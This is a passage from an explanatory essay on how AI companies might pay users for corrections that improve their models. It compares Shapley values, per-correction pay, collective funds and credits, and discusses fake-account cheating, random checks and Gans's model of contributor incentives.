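Suppose the company has $1,300 for A, B and C, or $100 for each point they added to the score. A and B each made ten corrections and C made 30. The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per correction | $260 | $260 | $780 | How many corrections each person made |
| Leave-one-out, scaled up to $1,300 | $325 | $325 | $650 | The score without each person |
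| Shapley value | $550 | $550 | $200 | The score for every combination |
| Equal shares | $433 | $433 | $433 | Who took part |

Payment per correction is the easiest method to run after equal shares, but it gives the most to the person who helped least. The image library Shutterstock uses a similar method. Its Contributor Fund divides a percentage of data-licensing revenue in proportion to how much each person contributed, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). Chaimanowong warns that paying by volume can encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-made material unless the buyer can detect it.

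Paying people by the estimated value of their contributions is fairer in theory, but Chaimanowong considers Shapley values practical only for dividing revenue among a few large data suppliers. Equal shares require no such estimate, but they ignore differences in how much each person's contributions are worth.

A company could also pay in service credits, such as a free month of the assistant. If a $20 monthly subscription costs the company $5 to run, giving a free month to a pharmacist who wouldn't otherwise have subscribed costs it only $5. Credits also avoid the need for millions of tiny bank transfers. But a credit is worth nothing to a pharmacist whose employer already pays for the assistant, and little to someone who wants to stop using it.

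Under a *collective fund*, the company would pay a group, such as a pharmacists' association, which could share out the money or spend it on something its members want. The company would need to know only the combined effect of the group's corrections, which it could estimate by training one model with them and one without. In the example, A and B's group would get $1,100 and C's would get $200. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence, which covers a whole body of work for one fee, can meet some financial aims without tracing individual contributions. It can't build anyone's reputation, because that depends on people knowing who did the work.

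Groups can cheat too. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes "shell company attacks", in which a supplier splits its data among several groups to raise its total value, and proposes a version of the Shapley value that resists them. A government could also set the terms by law. Chaimanowong says that the European Union has been considering a statutory licence, partly because separate negotiations tend to leave out independent creators.

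### How large the payments might be

Insiders told Perrigo that the market for expert training data could eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose it reaches $200 billion a year and AI companies also pay ordinary users a tenth of that amount, or $20 billion. Divided equally among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, that would be $40 a year each. This figure is probably too high, because it treats a hopeful forecast as annual spending and counts only one product's users.

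An expert annotator earning $50 an hour, which is also an assumption, would make $40 in 48 minutes. A contractor earning $1.50 an hour, the lowest pay Perrigo reports for contractors in Kenya, would need nearly 27 hours. The size of the share also depends on who counts as a contributor. If 1% of users made corrections that needed expertise and only they shared the money, each would get $4,000.

Another way to price a correction is by what the company would have to pay somebody else for it. At $50 an hour, the pharmacist's two-minute explanation of why patients take the medicine once a day would cost $1.67. One such explanation a week would earn her about $87 a year, roughly twice the equal share. A ten-second thumbs-down would cost about 0.4 cents at $1.50 an hour. Perrigo quotes Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers, as saying that low-paid work is growing and now includes a lot of checking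 of existing AI models. As long as companies can hire people on such terms, the price of a common judgement will probably stay low.

### What payment would do to the corrections

The pharmacist's edit is good evidence because she needed the leaflet to be right. If the company paid for each edit, some people would change sentences that were fine, and those edits would look the same in the log as real corrections. Others would ask for leaflets on obscure medicines just to find mistakes to correct. Those corrections might help the company, but the log would no longer show what people ordinarily need.

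People could also increase their pay by sending the same corrections from several accounts. Suppose A resubmits hers from a second account, and the copies don't change the test scores. B still adds 10 points when she arrives before both of A's accounts and 1 point otherwise, but she now arrives first only a third of the time instead of half, so her value falls from 5.5 to 4. A's two accounts get 3.5 each, so her total rises from 5.5 to 7. At $100 a point, A gains $150.

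Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that a rule that gives every account exactly its Shapley value will sometimes reward a person for splitting into several accounts. In their simulations, copying data across accounts raised a cheat's pay to 1.74 times the honest amount. Merging near-identical contributions before calculating the values reduced it to 0.96 times the honest amount.

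Merging works less well for corrections, because honest people often make the same correction. The company can't tell from the text whether the second "once" came from B or from A's other account. It needs evidence about the person, such as linked accounts or a professional licence. Burnat and Davidson note that splitting stops being profitable when each new identity costs more than it brings in. An email address is free, but a second pharmacist's licence would cost A far more than $150.

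Random checks would help deter people from inventing explanations. Suppose the company pays $1.67 per explanation and checks one in ten. A cheat gets away with it nine times out of ten, so the penalty for being caught has to be more than about $15 to make cheating unprofitable. The company could hold back that much of each person's earnings until it had checked some of their work, though honest contributors would have to wait for their money.

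Payment may also attract fewer good contributions than one would expect. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models a site like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. Contributors care about the site, so they benefit when anyone answers a question, but only the person who answers does the work, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else. Payment makes each contributor keener to answer, but it also makes waiting more attractive because the others are keener too.

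In the model, one contributor at a time sees the question, and she answers if her personal cost is below a limit *ĉ*, which satisfies

*αV* + *w* − *C* − *ĉ* = *αV* × *δP* / (1 − *δ* + *δP*)

*αV* is what an answer is worth to her, whoever writes it, *w* is the payment, and *C* is the part of the cost that is the same for everyone. *P* is the chance that the next contributor would answer, and *δ* is the fraction of the value that remains after a delay. The left side is what she gains by answering now when her cost is exactly at the limit, and the right side is what she can expect if she leaves the answer to others.

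Suppose an answer is worth $10 to a contributor, the common cost is $8, personal costs are spread evenly between zero and $10, and each delay loses a tenth of the value. Without pay, she answers only if her personal cost is below about 24 cents, as it is for about 2% of contributors. A $2 payment raises the limit to about 58 cents, or 6% of contributors. If she couldn't count on anyone else to answer, the same payment would raise the limit by the full $2. Gans also finds that a profit-seeking company will not pay for some worthwhile answers.

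The model fits the pharmacist's explanation better than her edit, because she has to correct a patient's leaflet herself. The model also assumes that the company can check every answer perfectly, for instance by running the code. A company can look up a dose, but it would struggle to check whether the warning about grapefruit juice belongs at the top.

The model can't show whether payment destroys goodwill, because Gans sets the personal satisfaction of answering to zero when he introduces payment. Elsewhere, he suggests that this satisfaction could fall if people dislike "gifting" their answers to commercial AI companies, and that payment might then have to replace it. The Wikidata contributors had a similar objection. A pharmacist might find $1.67 insulting after years of helping for free, or she might be more willing to help a profitable company if it paid her something.

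A company could avoid many of these problems by inviting some pharmacists to review leaflets for an hourly fee, instead of paying for each everyday edit. The pharmacists would earn the same whether or not they found mistakes, so they would have no reason to invent any, but they would also have less reason to look hard for real ones. The company would still need someone to check their work.
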